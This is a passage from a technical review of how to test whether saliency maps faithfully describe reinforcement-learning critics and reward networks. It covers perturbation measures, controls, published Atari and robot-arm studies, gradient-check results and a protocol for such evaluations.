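In the two-input example, the coin's brightness is 0.9, the enemy's is 0.6 and the gradient is (0, −0.5). If the experimenter dims each object by 0.1, the predicted changes p and the measured changes m are both (0, +0.05). If the experimenter removes each object instead, p is (0, +0.3) and m is (−1.0, +0.2).

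### Simple measures

| Measure | Definition | Score for removal | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | Length of p − m, divided by length of m | 0.99 | Which change caused the error |
| Cosine similarity | Σ p·m, divided by the product of the lengths | 0.20 | Overall scale |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | Correlation between the rank positions | −1 | Signs and sizes |
| Rank correlation, signed values | The same, with signs kept | +1 | Sizes |
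| Sign agreement | Share of changes with the same sign in both lists | 1 of 2 | Sizes |
| Top-k overlap, k = 1 | Share of the k largest entries that both lists have in common | 0 | Order within the top k, and everything below it |

Keeping the signs changes the rank correlation from −1 to 1. By absolute size, the gradient ranks the enemy first and removal ranks the coin first, but with signs, both rank the enemy first. Such choices have already caused a dispute about saliency maps for image classifiers. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that integrated gradients seemed insensitive to random weights because of choices in the rank correlation and the visual comparison.

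Relative error is the only measure in the table that requires p to have the right size. For a single change, it is 100 per cent for the coin and 50 per cent for the enemy, but it becomes meaningless for pixels whose measured effect is close to zero. Rank correlation has a related problem on game screens, where thousands of background pixels may differ in effect only by rounding error, yet their order counts as much as the order of the pixels that matter. Top-k overlap avoids this, but its chance level depends on k. In an 84 × 84 frame, which has 7,056 pixels, a random map overlaps by about 10 per cent when k is 700, and any map overlaps completely when k is 7,056.

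### Infidelity and sensitivity-n

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, combine the errors from many random changes in one number. Let Φ be the map and I a random vector to subtract from the observation. Infidelity is the average squared error of the map's prediction:

INFD = E[(Φ·I − (V(s) − V(s − I)))²]

If the perturbation I removes either the coin or the enemy with equal probability, the gradient's infidelity is (1.0² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.505. This value is hard to interpret alone because its unit is the square of V's unit. A map of zeros has an infidelity of (1.0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.52, so the gradient's is only 3 per cent lower. With steps of 0.1, the gradient's infidelity is 0.

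Infidelity penalises a map for having the wrong scale, which is unfair if a program has already rescaled the map for display. Multiplying the map by the constant that minimises the error removes this penalty. When every change has the same weight, the ratio of the remaining error to the blank map's error is 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity. Here that ratio is 0.96.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proposed sensitivity-n in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The experimenter picks many sets of n inputs, zeroes all the inputs in one set at a time, and computes the correlation between the resulting drop in output and the sum of the map's attributions over the set. The correlation doesn't depend on the map's scale or any constant offset, but the choice of n can change which map scores higher. For example, take two interchangeable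 coins and a key, with brightnesses x1, x2 and x3 all equal to 1, and let V = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.3·x3. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.3), and integrated gradients from a black baseline give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

| Map | Correlation, n = 1 | Correlation, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | +1 |

The gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps both come from correct code, but they agree with different measured changes. Removing one coin does not lower the network's output and removing the key lowers it by 0.3, which agrees with gradient times input. Removing both coins lowers the output by 1.0 and removing one coin and the key lowers it by 0.3, which agrees with integrated gradients.

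*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness (the drop in output after removing the marked features) and from sufficiency (the drop after keeping only those features). Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also contradict each other. According to the paper, measures differ in which changes they test, which response counts in the map's favour, and how they combine the results, and calling a map "faithful" doesn't specify these choices.

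### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two curves that most later studies use. A deletion curve tracks the model's output as pixels are removed from the image in order of importance, starting with the brightest on the map. A quick fall, and hence a small area under the curve, indicates a good map. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. Both curves use only the map's ranking of the pixels.

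In the two-input example, the gradient's order removes the enemy first, so V goes from 0.8 to 1.0 to 0, and the area under the curve is 0.70. Removing the coin first takes V from 0.8 to −0.2 to 0, with an area of 0.10. For insertion, the area is 0.10 for the gradient's order and 0.70 for the coin-first order, so the coin-first order scores better on both tests.

The curves suit a classifier, whose important pixels are supposed to raise the probability of the chosen class. Important pixels can either raise or lower V. In a state where a dangerous enemy has the largest effect on V, a correct map of absolute effects ranks the enemy first, but deleting the enemy raises V, so a standard deletion test counts this as a failure. Shanklin and colleagues note that for regression outputs, which include V, someone must first specify which changes count in the explanation's favour. An experimenter can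 plot |V(s′) − V(s)| instead of V, or delete the positive and negative parts of the map separately.

Deletion and insertion also test different parts of the input space. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. It also finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies delete or insert every pixel, but some stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of them.

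### Choices that change the score

Many programs scale each map so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. The map for a frame in which nothing affects V then looks as bright as the map for one in which the agent is about to lose a life. This scaling doesn't affect measures within one frame, such as cosine similarity, but comparing frames requires unscaled maps or one scale for the whole episode.

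Computing the correlation within each frame and then averaging is safer than pooling pairs from all frames. Suppose the predicted effects are (1, 2) in one frame and (11, 12) in another, and the measured effects are (2, 1) and (12, 11). The order is wrong in both frames, so the correlation within each is −1. Pooling all four pairs gives a correlation of 0.98, because both the predicted and measured effects are larger in the second frame.

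Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because the surrounding pixels remain, so they delete squares instead. When a check changes a whole object, the object's average brightness on a map of absolute gradients is not a substitute for the signed prediction g·d. If an object has two pixels with slopes of +1 and −1 and both darken by 0.5, the predicted effect is 0, although both pixels are bright on the map.

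An agent spends much of a game in situations where little is at stake, so scores measured on equally spaced frames can differ from scores measured on dramatic moments. In Huber and colleagues' benchmark of Atari agents, ranking 28 variants of an occlusion map on ten states gave almost the same order as ranking them on 1,000, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. The ten states had to be very different from one another. With a looser diversity requirement, the selection algorithm did worse than picking states at random.

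The measured output can be V or a Q-value. For a Q-value, the experimenter should keep the action fixed. Otherwise the best action may change partway through a deletion curve, and the curve would join values of different actions.

### Controls

A random map shows what score a method can reach by chance, which is sometimes surprisingly high. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) reports insertion scores on 2,000 photographs, where a random map beat plain occlusion on three of four image networks, in one case by 0.233 to 0.154. However, independent random pixels are a weak control for a smooth map. Stronger controls are random blobs of the same size, the map from another frame of the same game, and the brightness of the screen. Screen brightness contains no information about the network, so a saliency map that doesn't score higher than it gives little evidence about the network.

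Adebayo and colleagues compared maps before and after randomising the network's weights. In a finite-difference check, the experimenter can also keep the trained network's map and measure the changes in V on the randomised network. The agreement should disappear, and if it stays high, it comes from something both networks share, such as the bright objects in the image. Recomputing the gradient on the randomised network is a different test. Small-step agreement should then be as good as before, because backpropagation computes the correct gradient for any weights.

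Methods that use random samples, such as SmoothGrad or LIME, need to be run more than once on the same frame. If two runs correlate at 0.6 because of independent sampling noise, a single run's correlation with the measured effects cannot be expected to exceed √0.6, about 0.77. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison on other episodes and on agents trained from different random seeds.

### The benchmark on four Atari games

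Huber and colleagues used several of these controls. They trained DQNs on Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game: occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME and RISE. RISE covers the screen with random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. The study did not include gradient maps, so its results don't show whether backpropagation or perturbation gives better maps.

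The randomisation test replaced the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals using three similarity measures. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three. Most maps changed clearly, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. Covering circles in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up squared changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights. Adding up changes over actions cannot explain any such insensitivity in the blur method's map of V, because a critic has a single output. LIME's maps also stayed similar on one measure, probably because that measure detects edges and LIME divides a given frame into the same regions whatever the weights.

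The researchers tested fidelity by insertion because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. For each curve, they started with a screen covered in black or in random brightness and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. They measured the chosen action's Q-value as a stand-in for state value, and its advantage over the average action as a stand-in for action value.

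Scaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 gave standard deviations between 10 and 49 for the Q-value, because the agents sometimes valued a covered screen more than the real one, which inverted the curve. Huber and colleagues chose to divide by the original Q-value instead, because this reduced the standard deviations to between 1.1 and 2.1. Low variation is only weak evidence of a good measure, since a measure that always returned 1 would not vary at all.

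These are Huber and colleagues' average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
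| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that occlusion and RISE suit state value and SARFA suits action value. With a black cover, SARFA had the best advantage score in three games, so that part of the conclusion is fairly well supported. Occlusion, however, had the best Q-value score only in Pac-Man and Frostbite. LIME had the best in Breakout (7.48 against 3.16 for occlusion) and, narrowly, in Space Invaders. None of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that the researchers looked at marked the score display, while the other methods' maps often did. This fits the distinction between state value and action value, because the game score reflects how well the game is going but isn't needed for choosing a move.

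The choice of cover affects the scores at least as much as the choice of method. Changing occlusion's cover from black to grey lowers its Q-value score from 3.08 to 0.32 on the black test, below the random map, and raises it from 0.54 to 2.98 on the random test. Tuning may also have inflated all the scores, because Huber and colleagues used the insertion measure to choose the settings. They tried 4,918 combinations and picked the best on ten states from the stream of play, among those that took at most three seconds per map. For a map of V, the mean of the Q-values would be a cleaner target than the Q-value of one action.

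### A deletion test during play

Helmboldt's master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tested both gradient and perturbation maps. Two agents with the same architecture and settings learned Breakout, but only one received an end-of-game signal whenever it lost a life. That agent reached an average score of 380, and the other reached 38. At every time step, the program computed a map from the real frames and blackened the pixels with the highest saliency, and the agent acted on the altered frames. The measure was the smallest percentage of blackened pixels that reduced the game score to 5 per cent of normal, up to a limit of 10 per cent of the pixels.

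| Map | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift regions | Not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb regions | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

LRP did strikingly well for the stronger agent. Half a per cent of a frame is about 35 pixels, enough to cover the ball and part of the paddle. The score stayed near zero at all higher levels. The plain gradient also did well, better than SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods meant to clean it up.

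A serious weakness of the experiment is that each point on the curves comes from a single game. Scores are so noisy that the weaker agent sometimes reached twice its normal score with pixels missing. Using the first crossing of a threshold favors noisy curves, because one bad game is enough to cross it. Helmboldt notes that this happened with LRP and Guided Grad-CAM for the weaker agent.

The comparison also included no random map, and a map computed without using the network could have scored highest. No agent can play Breakout for long without seeing the ball, so a program that always marked the ball would score very well. Blackening does not change pixels that are already black, which penalised SmoothGrad for marking empty background. The usual LRP rule and gradient times input both assign zero to black pixels, so LRP marks only visible objects. Gradient times input would have been a good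 control because it shares this advantage.

RISE and LIME mostly marked bricks, and removing those ruined the agents' play although the ball and paddle remained visible. Helmboldt concludes that the two families of methods find different relevant regions and recommends using LRP and RISE together. The brick result could mean that the agents use the bricks as reference points, or that a black gap in an unusual part of the wall confuses them. The test measures the game score rather than V, so it would miss a change that lowered every Q-value equally, even if V fell sharply.

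### When the test resembles the map

Zuo, Khan and colleagues introduced VisionMask in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025). It is a separate network that learns to draw a mask for each action of a trained agent. They measured faithfulness by deletion, insertion, and accuracy, which is how often the agent picks the same action after seeing only the masked frame. They also measured how little the map changes between similar frames and how concentrated it is. All three faithfulness measures concern the agent's action or its probability, so they provide no evidence about maps of V.

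On Seaquest, VisionMask had an accuracy of 99.6 per cent, compared with 92.0 for RISE and 44.6 for the blur method. But VisionMask's training loss rewards masks that make the agent choose the same action, and the accuracy test applies the masks and fills the hidden pixels as in training. The test frames were new, so the result shows that the masks generalise. The blur method was not designed to preserve the agent's action, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about whether it measures the effects of blurring correctly.

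Large masks also tend to score higher on accuracy, because a mask that keeps every pixel never changes the action. Zuo and colleagues therefore penalise mask size during training. RISE's maps spread almost evenly over the frame, which helps explain both its high accuracy and its excellent stability score. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map has the best possible stability but explains nothing. The fill colour also affects insertion and deletion scores. In Super Mario Bros, using black instead of the background colour worsened VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8.

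Yeh and colleagues explain such results by proving that the best possible map under infidelity depends on how the pixels are changed. It is the gradient when single-pixel steps shrink towards zero, and when single pixels are removed it is the map that, once multiplied by the input, equals the occlusion map. The choice of test therefore determines in advance which of the two scores better. In the two-input example, a map made by removing each object scores perfectly on a test that removes each object, because the test repeats the measurements used to make the map.

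Such a match is useful for finding bugs, and the measurements are enough to answer the question of what happens when one object disappears. To compare maps fairly, the experimenter needs changes that were not used to build any of them. For example, removing objects in pairs is a demanding test of a map built from single removals, and letting the game redraw the screen without an object tests both blur maps and gradients. If no such change exists, a table of every map against every type of change, like the one from Huber and colleagues, at least shows the advantage a map has on the changes it was built from.

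### A protocol to fix in advance

The experimenter should write down the following before looking at any maps:

1. **The output and the map.** Name V, the mean of the Q-values, or the Q-value of one fixed action. Save the map with its signs, before smoothing or scaling.
2. **The perturbation.** Choose a main change that no competing map used in its construction, such as redrawing the frame without an object. Add black and blurred patches as secondary tests.
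3. **The step.** Apply fractions of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 of each change, with 64-bit arithmetic for the smallest. Compare the change in V with the same fraction of g·d.
4. **The states.** Take, for example, 200 states at fixed intervals from 20 episodes. Use other episodes for tuning the maps.
5. **The measure.** For signed maps that predict changes in V, use infidelity divided by the blank map's infidelity. Add up the squared errors over all states before dividing, because the blank map's error is close to zero wherever nothing affects V. Report the average rank correlation within frames as well, with signs, since a few dramatic frames can dominate the squared errors.
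6. **The controls.** Run a random map with similar blobs, a map from another frame, the screen's brightness, and the trained network's map against changes measured on a randomised network. Repeat any method that uses random samples.
7. **The decision rule.** State how far a map must beat the best control. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent evidence.
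8. **The report.** Publish the results for every map, perturbation and step, including those on which the favoured map lost.

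## Published disagreements between maps and measurements

Several papers report that a backpropagated map disagrees with another map or measurement of the same network. The cases below involve action scores, Q-values, hidden units and learned rewards, not V, and some compare two maps without measuring a change in any output. These papers are useful for checking a critic mainly because they identify causes of disagreement, most of which could affect V in the same way.

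### Robot arms and the size of a patch

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to act on camera images. They randomised the visuals during training for some agents, so that the real world would ideally look like one more variation. They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, judged that occlusion "subjectively works best overall", and used only occlusion for the rest of their analysis.

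The three maps describe different quantities. The occlusion score is the length of the change in the policy's logits when a patch is replaced, so it combines all actions and has no sign. Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each action and discards negative values. Dai and colleagues suggest that a mixture of positive and negative contributions may be one reason such maps are hard to interpret.

Replacing part of the image with a Gaussian blur also caused problems, because some agents seemed to mistake the blurred spot for the target they had to reach. Dai and colleagues call this a failing of the method, not necessarily of the agent. The artefacts disappeared when they replaced the blur with the matching patch of an image averaged over many frames. This average image also worked better than a black one as the baseline for integrated gradients.

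Since both methods used the average image by default, the choice of reference probably doesn't explain why occlusion still looked better. The most likely cause is that occlusion gives each patch a single score, which smooths the map, while integrated gradients score every pixel separately. One could test this by fixing an action, adding up the signed integrated gradients inside each patch, and comparing the sum with the drop in that action's logit when the patch is replaced. If the two numbers match, the maps differ only in resolution; otherwise, the patch interacts with the rest of the image. Dai and colleagues did not report such a comparison, and they caution that visual inspection of maps does not always agree with quantitative measures.

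### Bright regions beside the object

Researchers trained six networks to estimate Q-values in Breakout and compared gradient maps with LRP maps, without using perturbation. For the gradient maps, they squared the derivatives at each pixel, summed the squares over the input frames and took the square root. In the gradient maps for a sequence of 500 states, the area around the ball had more saliency than the ball itself, and the tunnel through the bricks had none. The LRP maps followed the ball more closely and showed saliency on the tunnel, so the researchers concluded that LRP gives the clearer picture.

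If the slope is correct, we should expect this result for the ball. A black pixel beside the ball is a place where the ball could be, and brightening it might change the Q-values more than slightly brightening or darkening the ball itself. The researchers offer much the same explanation. Such a map will confuse someone who wants to know what the network has detected, but it may accurately describe the effect of small changes.

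The tunnel is harder to explain. Its slope could be zero because of saturation, if the open tunnel has already had its full effect on the Q-values. Or the Q-values may not depend on the tunnel, and LRP's rules assign relevance to it anyway. Filling the tunnel with bricks in all four frames would test which explanation is right. If the Q-values changed a lot, the gradient missed a real dependence. If they didn't change, that would count against the LRP map. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues support the first explanation, since their critic's map highlighted the edge of the wall once the agent began to dig, but those were different agents trained with a different method.

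Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the saliency on each object instead of judging maps by eye. They built a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball could earn points, and in another the agent also gained a point whenever its paddle hit the second ball. They trained 50 agents on each variant. For LRP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur method, they added up the saliency on each object's pixels, averaged over a fixed set of frames.

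All four methods ranked the balls in the same order. Agents favoured the first ball in the first variant and the second ball in the other, and the difference was clearest with LRP. The methods disagreed about the rest of the screen. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps put more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background and gave the agent's score display more weight than LRP did.

Beylier and colleagues suggest that the three maps are too imprecise to separate neighbouring objects, so some of the paddle's saliency may land on the score when the paddle is near the top wall. This is plausible for the blur method, because blurring the score also blurs a paddle next to it, but it doesn't work in the same way for the plain gradient. The derivative at a score pixel is the effect of changing that pixel alone, so if the derivative is large, some part of the network responds to that pixel.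 The units that detect the paddle might respond to a bright pixel just above it, much as the Breakout networks seem to respond to bright pixels beside the ball.

The experiment's set-up allows another explanation. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps describe the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 512 units, instead of the agent's output. LRP starts from the output and weights each hidden unit by its relevance. A hidden unit that responds to the score but hardly affects the output would therefore make the score bright in the first three maps and leave it dark in the LRP map. The LRP rule for these agents also passes on only positive contributions, so it would miss a score display that acted mainly by lowering activations. Because these are actor-critic agents, the hidden layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate V, so even an accurate map of that layer does not show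 specifically what affects V.

Two easy tests could distinguish these explanations. The first is to repeat the sums using only frames in which the paddle is far from the score. If saliency spreads from the paddle, the extra weight on the score should disappear. The second is to compute all the maps for V, then erase the score and record the change in V. If the extra weight came from hidden units that do not affect V, both the gradient of V at the score and the change in V should be small.

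Beylier and colleagues also report a case in which a map agreed with an experiment on the agent. In Breakout, all four saliency methods showed that DQN agents gave the bricks much more weight than policy-gradient agents did. Enlarging the DQN replay buffer raised the LRP share of the bricks from about 25 to about 60 per cent. Agents with larger buffers also coped worse when the researchers altered the bricks' appearance. The averages cover only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker in a related algorithm. Still, the map predicted which agents would be vulnerable, which a similarity between two pictures could not establish.

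### Learned rewards

A learned reward function, like a critic, is a network that takes observations and returns a single number. It returns the reward for one step, whereas a critic estimates all future reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such networks using gradients, blurring and handmade inputs.

The researchers' first network scored moves in a small gridworld, where the agent should get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. The correct rule requires the first image, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the gradient was much larger for the second image, and they guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, returning 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not.

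Tests on hand-made inputs confirmed the guess. The network returned about 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal, and about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached one of two goals. With many goals on the screen, it returned a large negative number. This last result helps to explain why the gradient was a good guide here. The output kept falling as goals were added, so the effect of a visible goal had not levelled off, unlike the effect of the coin in the saturated example. The local slope could therefore agree in direction with the effect of a large change.

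For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred parts of the screen to see which ones affected the reward networks' output. The Breakout network responded most to the ball, and the Seaquest network to the score display. In Seaquest the score changes in the same frame in which the reward arrives, while in Breakout it changes one step later, too late to help predict the reward. Removing the score from the screen left the Breakout network's output unchanged and made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, as the blur maps had suggested.

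Michaud and colleagues' study can't show whether gradients or blurring work better, because it used gradients only in gridworlds and blurring only in Atari games. They matched the methods to the environments this way because they reasoned that single pixels matter in a gridworld, while the relevant features of an Atari game are blocks of pixels. They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and two other attribution methods, and found that these performed poorly. That may well be true of their networks, but "poorly" could mean that the maps were hard to read or that they were wrong about what affects the output. Only the second would be a disagreement with a measurement.

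### Slopes five times too steep

Among these cases, the closest to a small-step check comes from image generation. In *RiDEx*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to earn higher scores from learned reward models, including HPSv2 and PickScore, which rate images according to human preferences. The generator turns noise into an image over a series of steps. At each step, its network outputs a velocity, an array that determines how the unfinished image changes.

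Near the end of the process, the researchers computed the gradient of the reward with respect to the velocity. They moved the velocity along that gradient, once forwards and once backwards, by a fraction r of the velocity's length. They finished and scored both images, then divided the difference between the scores by 2r. This central difference should match the slope from backpropagation, which in this direction is the gradient's length.

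With r = 0.005, the signs agreed in all 32 states tested for each reward model. The sizes did not. The central difference was typically about a fifth of the slope, with a median ratio of 0.20 for HPSv2 and 0.21 for PickScore. Smaller steps hardly helped, as the average relative errors show:

| Step r | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| 0.005 | 0.735 | 0.726 |
| 0.0025 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
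| 0.001 | 0.665 | 0.659 |

If the function is smooth and the gradient is correct, making the step ten times smaller should reduce the error about a hundredfold, from 0.78 to less than 0.01. On two other tasks, which used CLIP (a network that compares images with text), the errors fell from 0.376 to 0.108 and from 0.351 to 0.137 over the same range. The tasks all used the same generator, so the preference models probably account for much of the mismatch.

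Yan and colleagues then tested whether the central difference at r = 0.005 or the length of the gradient better predicts where the reward responds most. For each of the 496 pairs formed by the 32 states, they checked whether each predictor gave the higher value to the state with the larger difference in reward at r = 0.0025. The central difference was right for 481 pairs with HPSv2 and 478 with PickScore, while the length of the gradient was right for 136 and 175.

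The reference ranking was itself measured with a finite step, half as long as the winning predictor's, so that predictor's 481 correct pairs mostly show that steps of similar size give similar results. The gradient's 136 correct pairs are more surprising, because guessing would get about 248 right. States with a longer gradient tended to respond less.

A simple model would account for all of these results. Suppose the backpropagated gradient is g = b + e. Here b describes the response to steps of the tested size, and e is a part at right angles to b that has no effect on such steps. The slope along g is |g|, but the central difference is

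b·g / |g| = |b|² / |g|

The central difference is never negative, so its sign agrees with the slope's. Its ratio to the slope is |b|²/|g|², which is 0.2 when e is twice as long as b. If |b| is similar in every state, states with a longer g have a smaller central difference, so the two measures rank the states in opposite orders. For example, if |b| is 1 in two states and |e| is 1 in the first and 3 in the second, their gradients have lengths 1.41 and 3.16, and their central differences are 0.71 and 0.32.

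The source of e can't be determined from the model. It could be an error in the backward pass, such as accumulated rounding, or a real slope that reverses within a thousandth of the velocity's length. Testing steps much smaller than 0.001 in 64-bit arithmetic would distinguish the two. As the steps shrink, the central difference should rise to meet the slope if e is real, or level off below it if e is an error.

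These figures can't be carried over to critics because they involve velocities rather than pixels, and an image reward rather than a value estimate. The same test can be run on critics, however. On 32 frames from an Atari agent, it would take one backward pass per frame and two forward passes for each step size. The result would be useful to anyone who compares the brightness of gradient maps between frames, because if a critic behaved like HPSv2, the frames with the brightest maps would tend to be those in which V responds least to a visible change.

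### Rough slopes

When a function is so rough that its slope reverses within a tiny distance, the slope is correct only at a point. This causes a different kind of disagreement from saturation, where the slope holds for some distance.

Suppose that V depends on an enemy's brightness x through

V = −0.5·x + 0.01·sin(2π·x/0.02)

The first term sensibly lowers V as the enemy gets brighter. The second is a ripple that never moves V by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 0.01·2π/0.02 = 3.14, about six times as steep as the first term. At x = 0.6 the total slope is −0.5 + 3.14 = 2.64, so the gradient implies that removing the enemy lowers V by 1.58, but removing it actually raises V by 0.3. At x = 0.61, fewer than three grey levels brighter, the slope is −3.64.

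Backpropagation computed this gradient correctly. Central differences give 2.64 with a step of 0.0001, 2.59 with 0.001, 1.88 with 0.004 (about one grey level), and −0.5 with 0.01. The map would pass a check with a small step, but it would have the wrong sign for every change large enough for a viewer to notice.

A sine ripple of amplitude a and wavelength w adds up to 2πa/w to the slope but changes V by at most 2a, however large the change in the input. Shortening the wavelength makes the gradient less accurate but doesn't increase the ripple's effect on V over large input changes. In a ReLU network, which contains no sine waves, a zigzag of many closely spaced kinks has the same effect. The unstable derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues found in an image classifier may be an example.

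Little in the training process obviously prevents ripples in V. The loss depends on V at the training frames, and a ripple of 0.01 adds at most 0.0001 to a squared error. If the targets are noisy, a little roughness may even help the network fit them.

### Slopes that disagree between neighbouring pixels

A gradient can also vary sharply from pixel to pixel rather than along the path of a change. If every pixel in an 8 × 8 patch has a slope of 0.1, brightening the whole patch by 0.5 changes V by 64·0.1·0.5 = 3.2. If each slope is randomly 0.1 or −0.1, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is 8·0.1·0.5 = 0.4. A map of absolute gradients is the same in both cases, but a blur or occlusion score can differ by a factor of eight, or 64 if the score is squared.

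This may be a common problem for critics that learn from images. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, describe spatially inconsistent gradients in the convolutional encoder as typical of temporal-difference learning from pixels. The critic's target in this method is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next observation, so the targets contain the critic's errors and change as it learns. A flexible encoder might fit such targets by relying on details of individual pixels that have little to do with the game.

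The gradients in question are those that train the encoder, not the input gradient in a saliency map, but the two are closely related. For a critic with a squared-error loss (V − y)², where y is the target, the gradient with respect to a feature map A is

2·(V − y)·∂V/∂A

For any one observation, the training signal is the slope of V multiplied by a single number, so if the signal has an inconsistent pattern across the feature map, the slope has the same pattern. Passing that slope back through the earlier layers gives the input gradient, and those layers could smooth out the inconsistency or preserve it.

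The usual remedy is to shift each training image by a few pixels at random. The critic must then give similar values to shifted copies of the same observation, so it gains little from patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Oppliger and colleagues trained agents to align crystals using X-ray diffraction images, and random shifts significantly helped both algorithms they tried, even though a sideways shift of such an image corresponds to a real rotation of the crystal. They measured learning by success rates, rewards and episode lengths, so their results are only indirect evidence about gradients and don't show whether the critics trained with shifts had cleaner saliency maps.

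One could test this directly by training two critics that differ only in whether they use random shifts. For each 8 × 8 patch, one would divide the absolute value of the summed slopes by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the slopes have the same sign and about 0.1 if the signs are random. If random shifts remove the inconsistency, the ratio should be clearly higher for the critic trained with them.

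### Measurements that separate the causes

When a gradient map disagrees with a blur or removal map of the same output, three measurements narrow down the reason: a small-step check in random directions, a comparison of the signed prediction g·d with the measured change, and an average of the gradient over noise too faint to see.

| Cause | Small-step check | g·d and the full change | Averaging over faint noise |
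|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the gradient code | Fails | Usually differ | Does not repair the map |
| Mixed signs under an absolute-value display | Passes | Agree | Changes little |
| Saturation | Passes | Differ | Changes little |
| Rough slopes | Passes if the step is small enough | Differ | Moves the gradient towards the large-scale slope |

The last column distinguishes roughness from saturation. In the ripple example, averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the ripple's contribution from 3.14 to 0.02, which leaves −0.48. The same noise does not change the result for the saturated coin. A sweep over step sizes also distinguishes the two causes, because the average slope of a rough function departs from the derivative almost immediately as the step grows, and then settles.

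The results for the two image rewards show that roughness and a code fault can look alike if the smallest finite-difference step is too large. Using smaller steps in 64-bit arithmetic can distinguish them.

Mixed signs are the easiest cause to overlook, because both maps are correct. If g·d matches the measured change for most patches, there is no disagreement about V.

Disagreement can also arise because the replacement attracts the agent, as the blurred spot did for some robot arms. Repeating the test with other replacements should reveal this. Another possible cause is that the maps describe different outputs, as in the two-ball Pong agents, in which case the three measurements can help only after both maps refer to the same output.

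### Training a policy until its maps agree

One can also train a network whose gradient and blur maps agree. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) wanted maps as readable as those from blurring but fast enough to compute in a moving car. On images from a driving simulator, a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds, while a new camera frame arrived every 0.05 seconds.

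Their method, DIGR, starts from a trained policy and proceeds as follows:

- compute blur maps of the original policy for between 1,000 and 10,000 observations, depending on the task, and scale each map so that its largest value is 1;
- create a new network with random weights;
- train it to give the same action probabilities as the original policy;
- at the same time, penalise its gradient at every pixel where the original policy's blur map is at or below 0.1.

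The penalty lowers the gradient where blurring had little effect, but does not raise it where blurring had a large effect. Because the penalty is applied to a gradient map divided by its own largest value, the network can also reduce the penalty by increasing the gradient at one relevant pixel, without lowering it at any other.

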